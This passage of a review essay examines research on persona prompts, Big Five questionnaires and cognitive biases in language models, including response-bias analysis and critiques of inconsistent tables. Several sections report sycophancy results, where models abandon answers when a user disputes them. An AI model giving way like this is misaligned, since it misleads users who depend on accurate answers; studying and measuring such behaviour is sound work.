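Some of the reversed results must also be wrong or come from a different formula. Mitigation can't exceed the original bias, since the best possible outcome is a bias of zero. GPT-4o's endowment effect was 4.27% without a persona, yet the table lists a mitigation of 161.35 for the reversed extraverted persona. In Llama 3 8B, the same persona has an anchoring mitigation of −0.999, which implies a difference of 1.058 between two rates that can't differ by more than 1. These entries are a reason not to rely on any single reversal, though they don't affect the ordinary personas.

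### Conscientiousness, agreeableness and the awareness prompt

He and Liu conclude that conscientious and agreeable personas may make models more receptive to debiasing. They tested this by adding an awareness prompt, "Be mindful of not being biased by cognitive bias," and comparing each persona's bias with and without it. The results varied widely by model and trait, and the prompt sometimes increased bias. They judge that it worked best overall with the conscientious persona. They single out only that trait when discussing the results, but add agreeableness in the abstract and conclusion.

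This is weak support for the claim, partly because there is no significance test. There is also more bias for a warning to reduce when the persona has increased it. The conscientious persona raised GPT-4o's decoy score from 0.036 to 0.228, so a warning that lowered it to 0.10 would produce a large reduction but still leave the model more biased than it was with neither instruction. A fair comparison would use the final bias score for each combination of persona and warning.

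Several other statements in the paper don't match its tables:

- He and Liu write that extraverted and agreeable personas tend to amplify the decoy effect and risk aversion. The agreeable persona reduced each of these biases in three of the four models.
- They describe Llama 3 70B as extremely risk-averse with the open persona, citing 0.428. That figure is the mitigation, and the bias was zero.
- They write that agreeableness consistently reduced the endowment effect. In GPT-4o the effect went from 4% to −10%, which is further from zero. The agreeable GPT-4o asked nothing at all for its possessions.

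Warning a model about a specific number has had clearer results than telling it to beware of cognitive bias. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had language models play a buyer and a seller haggling over 161 items from an online marketplace. In one condition they told the seller to open with a price above its target, and in another they also told the buyer that the seller was doing this. The high opening price made buyers pay more in all four main models. Informing the buyer recovered between a sixth and a half of the loss. With QwQ, a reasoning model, it recovered all of the loss.

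### Personality and anchoring in 322 negotiations

Takenami and colleagues also tested the link with personality statistically. They gave every buyer and seller a random level of each of the five traits, on a six-step scale from very low to very high, using adjectives that psychologists associate with each trait. They ran 322 negotiations per condition and defined a buyer's susceptibility as the value it lost when the seller opened with a high price.

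Across six buyer models and five traits, the 30 correlations between trait and susceptibility ranged from −0.092 to 0.100, and none was significant. With 322 negotiations, a correlation would have to reach about 0.11 to be significant, so the study could have missed a weak link in any one model, but a strong one would have shown up. The signs also varied across models. For instance, the correlation with conscientiousness was positive in five models and negative in QwQ.

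The near-zero results from the negotiations may differ from the large persona effects in He and Liu's tables partly because every buyer in the negotiations had a persona. If most of a persona's effect comes from having a character at all, that effect would be the same for every buyer and would not show up in the correlations, which would reflect only the effect of the trait. The near-zero results are roughly consistent with this explanation.

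There are other possible reasons. Each susceptibility score comes from only two negotiations, so it is noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero, as it does in studies of people. A correlation would also miss a trait that mattered only at its extremes. An opening price also carries some real information about what the seller hopes to get.

### Threshold priming in relevance judgements

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues reported a more positive result for a bias called threshold priming. Companies and researchers use language models to judge how relevant documents are to a search query, often in batches. Human judges tend to rate later documents in a batch more generously if the first ones are poor, and more harshly if the first ones are good.

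Chen and colleagues built pairs of document batches. Both batches in a pair ended with the same documents, which had a relevance of 1 or 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, but one opened with irrelevant documents (0) and the other with highly relevant ones (3). They measured the priming effect as the absolute difference between the shared documents' average scores in the two batches. The opening and closing parts each had four or eight documents, which gives eight configurations when combined with the shared documents' two relevance levels. The study covered 49 search topics, with ten trials per topic.

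The ten personas were a high and a low version of each Big Five trait. A language model listed keywords for each personality, then turned them into a prompt. For each persona, the table shows in how many of the eight configurations the priming effect was smaller than without a persona.

| Persona | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High openness | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Low openness | 4 | 5 | 6 |
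| High conscientiousness | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Low conscientiousness | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| High extraversion | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Low extraversion | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| High agreeableness | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Low agreeableness | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| High neuroticism | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Low neuroticism | 6 | 6 | 6 |

According to the abstract, high openness and low neuroticism consistently reduce priming. Low neuroticism did so in six of eight configurations in every model. High openness worked well in the Llama models but reduced priming in only two of eight configurations in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Low conscientiousness matched low neuroticism overall, reducing priming in 18 of 24 configurations, which fits poorly with He and Liu's view of conscientiousness as the helpful trait.

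Again, the model seems to matter at least as much as the trait. Across all ten personas, the persona beat the default in 34% of configurations in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 61% in Llama 3 70B and 75% in Llama 3 8B. Both high and low neuroticism helped Llama 3 8B most of the time, while neither high nor low agreeableness ever helped GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The study counts only the configurations in which each persona reduced priming, not the size of the reduction, so a persona with a trivial effect in all eight would get a perfect score. It has no significance tests. If each configuration were an independent coin toss, a persona with no effect would still appear to reduce priming in six or more of the eight about 14% of the time, and the configurations aren't independent, because they share topics. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check whether the personas kept the relevance judgements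 accurate. This is a serious gap, because a model that gave every document a 2 would show no priming but would be useless as a judge.

### Bias or general competence?

A persona might change a bias score just by making the model better or worse at the task. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) measured how much personas affect five models' performance on standard benchmarks. The researchers described each personality with a string of adjectives, such as "extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy".

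The low-conscientiousness persona cut GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 84.6% to 67.8%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, its score fell from 83.2% to 44.4%. The model still had the knowledge, but it was imitating a careless person's mistakes. DeepSeek-V3, given the same instruction, lost only about one point on MMLU, so models differ a lot in how much a persona affects their answers. The high-conscientiousness persona left all five models within two points of their normal MMLU scores and never improved them.

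These results make it risky to interpret a difference between high and low conscientiousness as a difference in bias. If a careless persona makes more errors of every kind, it will also fail more of the bias questions that have a right answer. On questions with no right answer, carelessness could raise or lower the score. An experimenter would need to give each persona some ordinary questions of similar difficulty and check that its accuracy hadn't changed, which He and Liu didn't do.

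Fitz and colleagues also ran a test of sycophancy, in which a user disputes the model's answer and the experimenters count how often the model changes it. Here the trait does seem to matter:

| Answers changed when disputed (%) | No persona | Low agreeableness | Neutral | High agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.2 | 6.4 | 37.6 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.7 | 58.1 | 73.5 | 91.5 |
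| Llama 4 Maverick | 62.5 | 23.9 | 31.6 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 13.2 | 26.1 | 40.0 |

All five models gave in more often with the agreeable persona than with the disagreeable one, usually by a wide margin. This is the best evidence in these studies that the content of a persona can shift a systematic error in a predictable direction. The result isn't very surprising, because the low-agreeableness prompt tells the model to be "extremely distrustful" and "extremely uncooperative", which is close to telling it not to give in. A description of an agreeable person, however, gives no guidance on how to respond to an arbitrary number.

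The neutral column is the control that He and Liu's study lacks. It shows that a persona neither high nor low in agreeableness reduced answer-changing in every model. Neutral personas for the other four traits did the same in all five models. It isn't obvious why a persona that is neither introverted nor extraverted would make a model stand by its answers. Fitz and colleagues point out that models aren't neutral by default, so a neutral persona does change them. But these prompts also changed traits they didn't mention. After the prompt for neutral extraversion, GPT-4.1's questionnaire score for agreeableness fell from 4.13 to 3.17 on a five-point scale, and its scores on the other traits moved to the midpoint or very near it.

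The same pattern appears when researchers intervene inside the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, induced high and low levels of each trait by changing the activity of selected neurons in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, all ten personalities improved the models' ability to follow precise instructions by 11 to 15 points, but worsened their performance on a set of hard reasoning problems by as much as 39.5 points. Since both high and low levels of a trait hurt reasoning, the intervention itself probably does the damage, and the personality determines how much. The effects on reasoning were much smaller in a 14-billion-parameter model, so larger models may be less fragile.

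### Playing a character and having a disposition

Persona effects may also come from what a model has read about how people like the persona behave. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several actors give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line and many participants repeat it. Bose varied whether the prompt named the experiment and whether it used the original lines or invented strings of symbols that a model is unlikely to have seen.

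Llama 3.3 70B almost never conformed without a persona, even when the prompt named the experiment. When Bose added that the model was warm and cooperative and valued group harmony, it conformed in 46% of the trials with lines but only 4% of those with symbols. The model seems to have combined a famous experiment with a character who would be expected to conform in it, since a general disposition to agree with others should have carried over to the symbols. The larger gpt-oss-120B conformed in 97% of the trials with lines and 86% of those with symbols, so recall of the original experiment can't explain every persona effect.

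Bose treats these results as the effects of an instruction and doesn't claim that the sentence gave the model a trait, partly because the sentence's wording overlaps with the behaviour under test. That seems the right way to read all of these studies. They show how far a prompt can push a model's answers, so a company that gives its admissions or pricing assistant a cheerful personality should test the assistant with that personality switched on. A persona that reduces one bias can also increase another. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) similarly argues that steering a model with personas redistributes social bias rather than reducing it.

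He and Liu acknowledge, though, that prompted traits may not reflect how models normally behave. They also note that they tested only four models and eight biases, with structured prompts and largely synthetic data, and that awareness prompts may work less well than further training. A persona can also change how a model describes itself without changing what it does. Because all these experiments assign the trait, they don't show whether a model that is agreeable without prompting is also more biased. Answering that requires measuring the traits of many models with no character assigned, and checking that the measurements are valid.

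## Personality questionnaires given to 56 models

Researchers compute a trait score by averaging a model's ratings, from 1 to 5, of statements such as "I am the life of the party." They would get a score even if the model ignored the statements, so they have to show separately that the score measures a trait.

### The case for the questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough attempt to show this in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory. They also used 11 scales for characteristics associated with personality in people, such as aggression and creativity.

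One set of answers per model gives no correlations to analyse, so the researchers gave each model every item in 1,250 different prompts. Each prompt combined one of 50 short biographies with one of five phrases introducing the item and one of five wordings of the response scale. Each prompt contained only one item, and the model's answer was the scale point to which it assigned the highest probability.

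The scores then had to pass several tests. Answers to items on the same scale had to be consistent, with a reliability of at least 0.70. Scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had to have a correlation of at least 0.60, and this correlation had to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Finally, the scores had to relate to the other scales as they do in people, so that more agreeable answers went with less aggressive ones. The table shows the results of the two tests comparing the questionnaires for nine of the models.

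| Model | Correlation for the same trait | Margin over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 70B, pretraining only | 0.00 | −0.02 |

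Large instruction-tuned models did well, and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B did best overall. All six models that were only pretrained failed, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.05. The version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits the conclusion to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

All the variation in these correlations comes from the prompts. One biography includes "I'm usually very shy" and another "People notice how organized I am". If GPT-4o is given the first and then gives introverted answers on both questionnaires, it has stayed in character. The 0.90 correlation therefore shows that GPT-4o can play many characters consistently, but not that it has a different personality from Llama 2.

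### Separating a trait from a response bias

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave the IPIP-NEO questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models without assigning them a character, one item per conversation. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families. They compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

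The method relies on good questionnaires having items worded in both directions for each trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreeing means more of the trait, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreeing means less. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a model that merely tends to pick high numbers agrees with both.

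Meyer and colleagues write each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the model's trait, b is its response bias and ε is whatever is peculiar to that item. The factor k is 1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. If we average over enough items for ε to cancel out, the forward mean F and the reverse mean R are

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait has opposite signs in the two lines, but the response bias has the same sign in both. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore removes b, and adding them removes θ:

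θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

For example, suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a scale with midpoint 3. Its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, which is nearly neutral. Its response bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0, or one point towards agreement.

Ordinary scoring can hide this. It flips the reverse-keyed answers around the midpoint, so 3.8 becomes 2.2, and then averages all the answers. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the result is θ + (1 − 2p)b. The model in the example would score 4.2 on a questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items, 3.8 if a fifth were reverse-keyed, and 3.2 if half were. With only reverse-keyed items, it would score 2.2 and look unusually calm.

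### Opposite signs in models and people

The same equations can be used to test whether a group of respondents varies more in the trait or in response bias. If respondents differ only in the trait, those with higher forward means have lower reverse means, so the correlation between the two is negative. If they differ only in response bias, both means rise and fall together, so the correlation is positive. If they differ in both, the covariance of F and R equals the variance of b minus the variance of θ, which is positive when response bias varies more and negative when the trait does.

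| Trait | 56 models | 51 models, without constant responders | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.73 | 0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.59 | −0.82 |

The correlation is strongly positive for models on every trait and strongly negative for people. The middle column leaves out five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items, including Llama 3.2 1B and the 30-billion-parameter TildeOpen. Without them, the correlation for models is weaker but still positive.

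Response bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance that trait and response bias produce together, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, this share is 84% in models and 9% in people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81 to 90% in models and from 9 to 16% in people. These percentages assume that trait and response bias are unrelated across respondents, but the sign of the correlation doesn't depend on that assumption.

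Another possible explanation is that models misread negated statements, which are common among reverse-keyed items. When Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis without the negated reverse-keyed items, no correlation changed by more than 0.08.

Sycophancy doesn't explain the pattern well either. A sycophantic model would tend to agree, but some models leaned towards disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise describes some models that strongly favour "yes" and others that strongly favour "no", and finds extreme preferences in current reasoning models too.

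The percentages describe differences between models, so, as in the reliability paradox, response bias could account for a large share simply because all the models were, for example, equally and highly agreeable. In these data, though, most models had trait estimates near the midpoint, which is also the estimate a model would get if its answers didn't depend on the items' content.

### Size and proprietary models

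Model size made little difference to the strength of response bias. Among the 46 open models, the correlation between the two was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and never significant. With 46 models, a correlation would have to reach about −0.29 to be significant, so larger models could still show modestly less response bias.

The ten proprietary models had less response bias than the open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias was the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, but newer and more capable models do seem to have less response bias.

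Meyer and colleagues nonetheless conclude that even the most capable models remain outside the human range. They rely partly on a comparison with the average person. Across a set of personality and risk measures, response bias is 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which are assessed individually. Averaging thousands of people removes noise, but it also cancels real response biases that point in opposite directions.

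### How the choice of items changes the profile

To test whether the problem extended beyond the IPIP-NEO, Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking, including choices between lotteries. Here the equivalent of a reverse-keyed item is a problem that labels the risky option A instead of B. A model with a preference for risk should then switch from B to A, rather than keep choosing B because of a preference for that letter.

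The 29 measures differed greatly in their share of reverse-keyed items, and the models looked less consistent on measures with a larger share. The correlation between this share and the average agreement between items was −0.95 in the models and −0.41 in people. On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, reliability ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which a psychologist would normally take as good evidence of a trait. On balanced measures, the agreement between items fell to about zero. The relationship held under all ten ways of questioning the models, including reversing the whole response scale and leaving earlier items visible.

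A researcher could therefore determine a model's measured personality by choosing which items to include. When Meyer and colleagues scored the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately, they got noticeably different profiles for the same model, even for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. The differences were larger on the risk measures than on the personality scales, so replacing questionnaires with choice tasks doesn't avoid the problem.

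In one of those tasks, a series of choices between described gambles, the position of the risky option depends on whether the gamble involves gains or losses, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that, like most people, avoided risk with gains and sought it with losses would always choose the same label, and the method would count this cognitive bias as a response bias. The flaw affects only one of the 29 measures, so it can't account for the overall pattern.

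The IPIP-NEO is nearly balanced, so response bias can't produce high reliability on it. GPT-4o still had a reliability of 0.95 to 0.97 on all five traits across 1,250 prompts, so the biographies must have changed how it responded to the content of the items. Serapio-García et al. and Meyer et al. can both be right, because assigned characters produce real differences in one model's answers, while the differences between models without a character come mostly from response bias.

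### Individuality in 74.9 million word ratings

Models might still differ in stable ways that human questionnaires miss. *Machine individuality*, by Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), looked for such differences in ten open models. Wulff also co-wrote the study of 56 models. Each model rated 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete, funny or masculine a word is. The human studies they drew on didn't cover every word on every scale, but each model rated every word on all 14 scales five times, for a total of 74.9 million ratings across the ten models.

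They split each rating into parts:

rating = μ + τ + β + ι + ε

Here μ is the overall average, τ is the part of a word's rating that the models share, and β is the model's general tendency to rate high or low. The important term is ι, the model's consistent deviation on that word, and ε is the variation when the same model rates the same word again. If a model rates every word half a point more masculine than the others do, that half point is part of β, the counterpart of response bias. If the model is average overall but rates "thunder" a point more masculine than the others do every time, the extra point is part of ι.

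On average, ι accounted for 16.9% of the variance, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. Kriegmair and Wulff also simulated data with no model-specific opinions, and ι stayed below 0.04%. Agreement between models accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and general tendencies and noise accounted for about half.

Most of the 16.9% probably reflects real differences in how individual models judge words, though some may come from how they use the scale. If one model uses the ends of the scale more than the others, it will rate exciting words higher and dull words lower, and the equation will count these differences as opinions about words. But stretching the scale would shift every model's deviations along the same shared ranking, so one model's deviations would predict another's about as well as its own. In the data, a model's deviations on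 13 scales predicted its deviations on the fourteenth 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' deviations did.

This result doesn't contradict the 81 to 90% for response bias, because the two measure different things. The questionnaire study averages over dozens of items to test whether models differ along a human trait. A model's peculiar answer to one item falls into ε, which averages out. The study ran the models at temperature 0, so ε contains no random sampling and may consist largely of the kind of individuality that Kriegmair and Wulff measured. Their 16.9% is also a share of all the variation in single ratings, whereas the 81 to 90% excludes item-level variation.

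Models can thus have many stable quirks without being more or less neurotic overall. A model might consistently endorse "I worry about things" unusually strongly and "I get stressed out easily" unusually weakly. This weakens the case that the Big Five predict models' biases, but models could still have other kinds of traits. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the quirks persist in ordinary conversation or predict anything else a model does.

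### Does a model give the same answers twice?

A trait should also stay stable under changes that have nothing to do with it. *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) tested this in 25 open models with more than two million answers. The models completed the Big Five Inventory and a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They answered the items in 250 different orders, with their earlier answers kept in the conversation. In other runs the researchers reworded each item in 100 ways or removed the conversation history.

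Changing only the order of the questions changed the models' answers. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Rewriting items to suit a chatbot, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", didn't make the answers more consistent.

That 0.3 is the standard deviation for single items. Trait scores may vary less, because the Big Five Inventory averages about nine items per trait. If the order affected each item independently, the standard deviation of the trait score would be only about 0.1. If it shifted all the answers in one direction, averaging would reduce the variation much less, or only to the extent that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items cancelled out. Tosato and colleagues did not have a group of people take the test 250 times, so we can't say how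 much steadier people would be.

Seeing their earlier answers in the conversation history made models below 50 billion parameters much more variable and larger models more consistent, although there were only four larger models. Letting models reason before answering generally increased the variation, apparently because they came up with different justifications on different runs. The reasoning experiment used a higher temperature than the others, but the comparison models without reasoning used the same temperature.

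Other studies found more stable scores. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that repeated measurements hardly varied under neutral conditions, but that describing a setting or a life event shifted the scores. After a story about a relationship or a marriage, Gemini 2.0 Flash's extraversion rose by up to 9.3 points on the benchmark's scale, while location shifted GPT-4o-mini's scores less. *Stable Personas* (2026) followed models with an assigned character through long conversations. Their self-reports changed by 0.2 points or less on average between the sixth and eighteenth turns, although observers' ratings of the strongest characters fell.

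These results are compatible if a model has a steady default that context can shift. But a default's steadiness does not show that it is a trait. The five models that answered all 300 items with the same number would score perfectly on any test of repeatability. Meyer and colleagues found that response biases are themselves fairly stable within a questionnaire, so a model can have a recognisable and repeatable profile that consists mostly of a tendency to choose certain answers.

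### When a trait seems to predict a bias

Response bias particularly threatens the claim that cognitive biases vary with traits, because it can affect both measurements. If ten models are equally agreeable but differ in how strongly they prefer high numbers, those with the strongest preference will look the most agreeable on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items.

Suppose the same models took the equipment test from the beginning, where the options run from 0% to 100%. A model with no preference for the highest option might score 0.29, as in the worked example there, while one that always picks the highest option would answer 100% both times and score zero. The models that seemed more agreeable would therefore show less anchoring. A researcher might report that agreeableness protects models from anchoring, even though the models didn't differ in agreeableness.

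Malberg and colleagues reverse the order of the options in half the tests, which solves only part of this problem. The reversal keeps a preference for the last option from being mistaken for a preference for high percentages. But a model that always picks the last option still scores about zero on average, because it isn't responding to the anchor. Position preference affects tests without a control version more, because it directly changes the count of biased answers if those answers often appear in the same position.

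Response bias can also hide a real link. Suppose the true correlation between neuroticism and anchoring across models is 0.5, and response bias does not affect the anchoring scores. If the figures for the 56 models apply, only 16% of the stable differences between models on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would reflect neuroticism. The observed correlation would be 0.5 × √0.16, or 0.2. With 56 models, it would need to be about 0.26 to be significant, so a researcher would probably miss the link.

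We don't know how much this distorts real studies. Meyer and colleagues did not test their models for anchoring or similar biases. They found that response bias carries over less well between questionnaires and choice tasks than within a single questionnaire, so the confound could be small when the trait and bias measures look very different. A study that correlates traits with biases should still rule it out, which would take few extra resources.

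The simplest check is to use a balanced questionnaire, calculate θ and b separately, and see which correlates with the bias scores. Scoring the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately also helps. Once the reverse-keyed answers are flipped, the forward-keyed score is θ + b and the reverse-keyed score is θ − b. Both scores should correlate with anchoring in the same direction if the trait matters, but the correlations will have opposite signs if only the response bias matters. A researcher could run this check on existing data.

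For questionnaires with no reverse-keyed items, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale on half of the items, so that 1 sometimes means strong agreement. Nobody had tested this when they proposed it. Another option is to take the two measurements in different formats, for instance by letting the model write any number in the anchoring test, so that a preference among labelled options can't affect both.

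Researchers can also measure the preference directly and remove it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites a 2021 method that gives a model an input with no content, records the probability it assigns to each answer, and divides its later answer probabilities by these values. This kind of calibration often works for yes-or-no preferences. It requires access to the probabilities, which developers of proprietary models don't always provide, and it can't give the model an opinion it never had.

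That last problem may be the hardest. Balancing the items removes response bias from the trait score, but the score will still be mostly noise if the remaining answers barely agree with one another. A study should split a balanced questionnaire into two balanced halves and check that models with high scores on one half also have high scores on the other. If they don't, researchers can't tell from a near-zero correlation with anchoring whether traits matter. The study should also control for general ability, since weak models may both show response bias on questionnaires and fail bias tests because they misunderstand the questions.

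## Whether self-described traits predict behaviour

A questionnaire score would be useful if it predicted what a model does, whatever it measured. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks from psychology experiments, and found almost no reliable connection. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the broad personality questions were to blame by asking about the specific behaviour instead. The answers to these questions predicted behaviour much better, but for most models the connection disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations.

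### Self-reports before and after post-training

Han and colleagues used the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. They first compared six small base models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters), which had only been pretrained, with versions of the same models that had also been post-trained through instruction tuning, preference training or both. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts (standing instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant") and three temperatures.

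The post-trained versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base models did. Their answers also varied 40% less for the Big Five and 45% less for self-regulation, although the paper elsewhere gives the drop as 60 to 66%. The reduction was significant for every trait except agreeableness. The correlations between traits were also more like those in people. For example, runs with higher neuroticism had lower self-regulation, a pattern missing in the base models.

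Post-training therefore makes a model's description of itself more consistent and more flattering. Consistency alone isn't evidence of a trait, because Meyer and colleagues found that response bias is consistent too.

### Four tasks, and which of them test for cognitive bias

For the behavioural tests, Han and colleagues used the six small post-trained models and six larger ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. There were four tasks:

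- **Risk-taking.** The model sees 32 face-down cards, most of which win points. A few lose points and end the game. It chooses how many to turn over.
- **Social bias.** The model gets the names of two groups, such as Black and White, and a list of words such as "peace" and "violence", and assigns one of the groups to each word.
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions and rates its confidence from 0 to 10, then sees its answer again and gives a second rating. One score compares confidence with accuracy, and another compares the two ratings.
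- **Sycophancy.** The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user who prefers the opposite answer. The score is the share of dilemmas on which it switches.

Only the honesty task measures an accepted cognitive bias, overconfidence. Teovanovic and colleagues included it among the seven biases they measured in students, and it can be judged by comparing confidence with accuracy. But the task doesn't compare prompts that differ only in one irrelevant element, so it can't show what causes the overconfidence.

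The sycophancy task does have such a pair, which makes it the closest of the four to an anchoring test. But a user's moral opinion isn't clearly irrelevant, and the dilemmas have no correct answer. The task also lacks a control in which the model sees a dilemma twice without an opinion, so some switches may be random.

The word task measures a stereotype and the card task measures a preference, so neither measures errors in decisions. Turning over many cards is a mistake only relative to the odds, and neither team scored it that way. In one round of Kocielnik and colleagues' version, each card wins 15 points, and either of two losing cards wipes out the winnings and takes away another 75. Turning over seven cards gives the highest average score. A model that turned over two would be further from that number than one that turned over ten, but it would be scored only as more cautious.

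### Significant in either direction

For each model and task, Han and colleagues tested whether a trait score predicted the behaviour, and whether the association ran in the direction they expected from research on people. For example, they expected more agreeable models to be more sycophantic. About 24% of the associations were significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, where chance would give 50%. The percentages reported for each trait imply 84 significant associations, 44 of them in the expected direction. Agreeableness matched expectations most often, in 12 of 16 significant associations, and neuroticism least often, in 3 of 10.

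If there were no associations, only about 5% of the tests should have been significant, so the self-reports and the behaviour may be somewhat related. But a link is of little use if its direction isn't known in advance. Higher agreeableness went with significantly less sycophancy among the small models and significantly more among the large ones.

The largest models matched the human pattern more often. Counting all associations, significant or not, the share in the human direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Only Qwen3's result, 23 of 28 predictions, was clearly better than chance. Random guessing would do at least that well about once in 2,000 attempts, though the predictions aren't independent because every task uses the same six trait scores. Kocielnik and colleagues later tested a Qwen3 model of the same size on similar tasks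 and found an average correlation of only about 0.08 between its Big Five scores and its behaviour.

A more basic problem with this design is that the associations come from runs of a single model, GPT-4o, which differ only in system prompt, temperature and random seed. They show whether GPT-4o is more sycophantic on runs in which it describes itself as slightly more agreeable, not whether agreeable models are more sycophantic than disagreeable ones.

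The trait scores in the earlier study may have been too unstable to predict much about behaviour. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave their models the Big Five questionnaire twice under identical settings, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.01 for openness to 0.10 for neuroticism. A score's correlation with behaviour in another conversation can't exceed the square root of that figure, which is 0.1 for openness and about 0.3 for neuroticism. If the earlier study's scores were equally unstable, we would expect mixed results even if models did have traits that guided their behaviour.

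### An agreeable persona

Han and colleagues also tried to change the trait with persona prompts such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." The persona had a coefficient of β = 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness, but only 0.03 for sycophancy (p = 0.67).

These coefficients come from a logistic regression that predicts from a score whether the persona was active, so they don't measure how far each score moved. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplies the odds that the persona was active by about 52, while the same increase in the sycophancy score multiplies them by 1.03. The persona is therefore easy to detect from a model's self-reports but nearly impossible to detect from how often the model gives in to a user.

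The second result varied with the wording of the persona, which the headline figure does not show. Across three wordings, the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and the highest value was significant. The null result was more consistent for a persona with strong self-regulation, which raised self-reported self-regulation under all three wordings but had no significant effect on risk-taking under any of them.

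This null result seems to conflict with Fitz and colleagues, who found that models gave in to users much more often with an agreeable persona than with a disagreeable one. But most of that gap came from the disagreeable persona. The agreeable persona clearly increased answer-changing in only two of their five models when compared with no persona, which is the only comparison Han and colleagues made. Post-trained models already describe themselves as agreeable, so telling them to be agreeable may change little, and a disagreeable persona would have been a stronger test. The null result also can't be extended to every bias, since He and Liu's personas changed some anchoring and framing scores a great deal, though in no consistent direction.

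### Questions about the behaviour itself

Broad traits predict specific acts weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Psychologists get better predictions from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. In this theory, a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. The intention then predicts the act. Across many human studies, intention correlates with behaviour at about 0.47.

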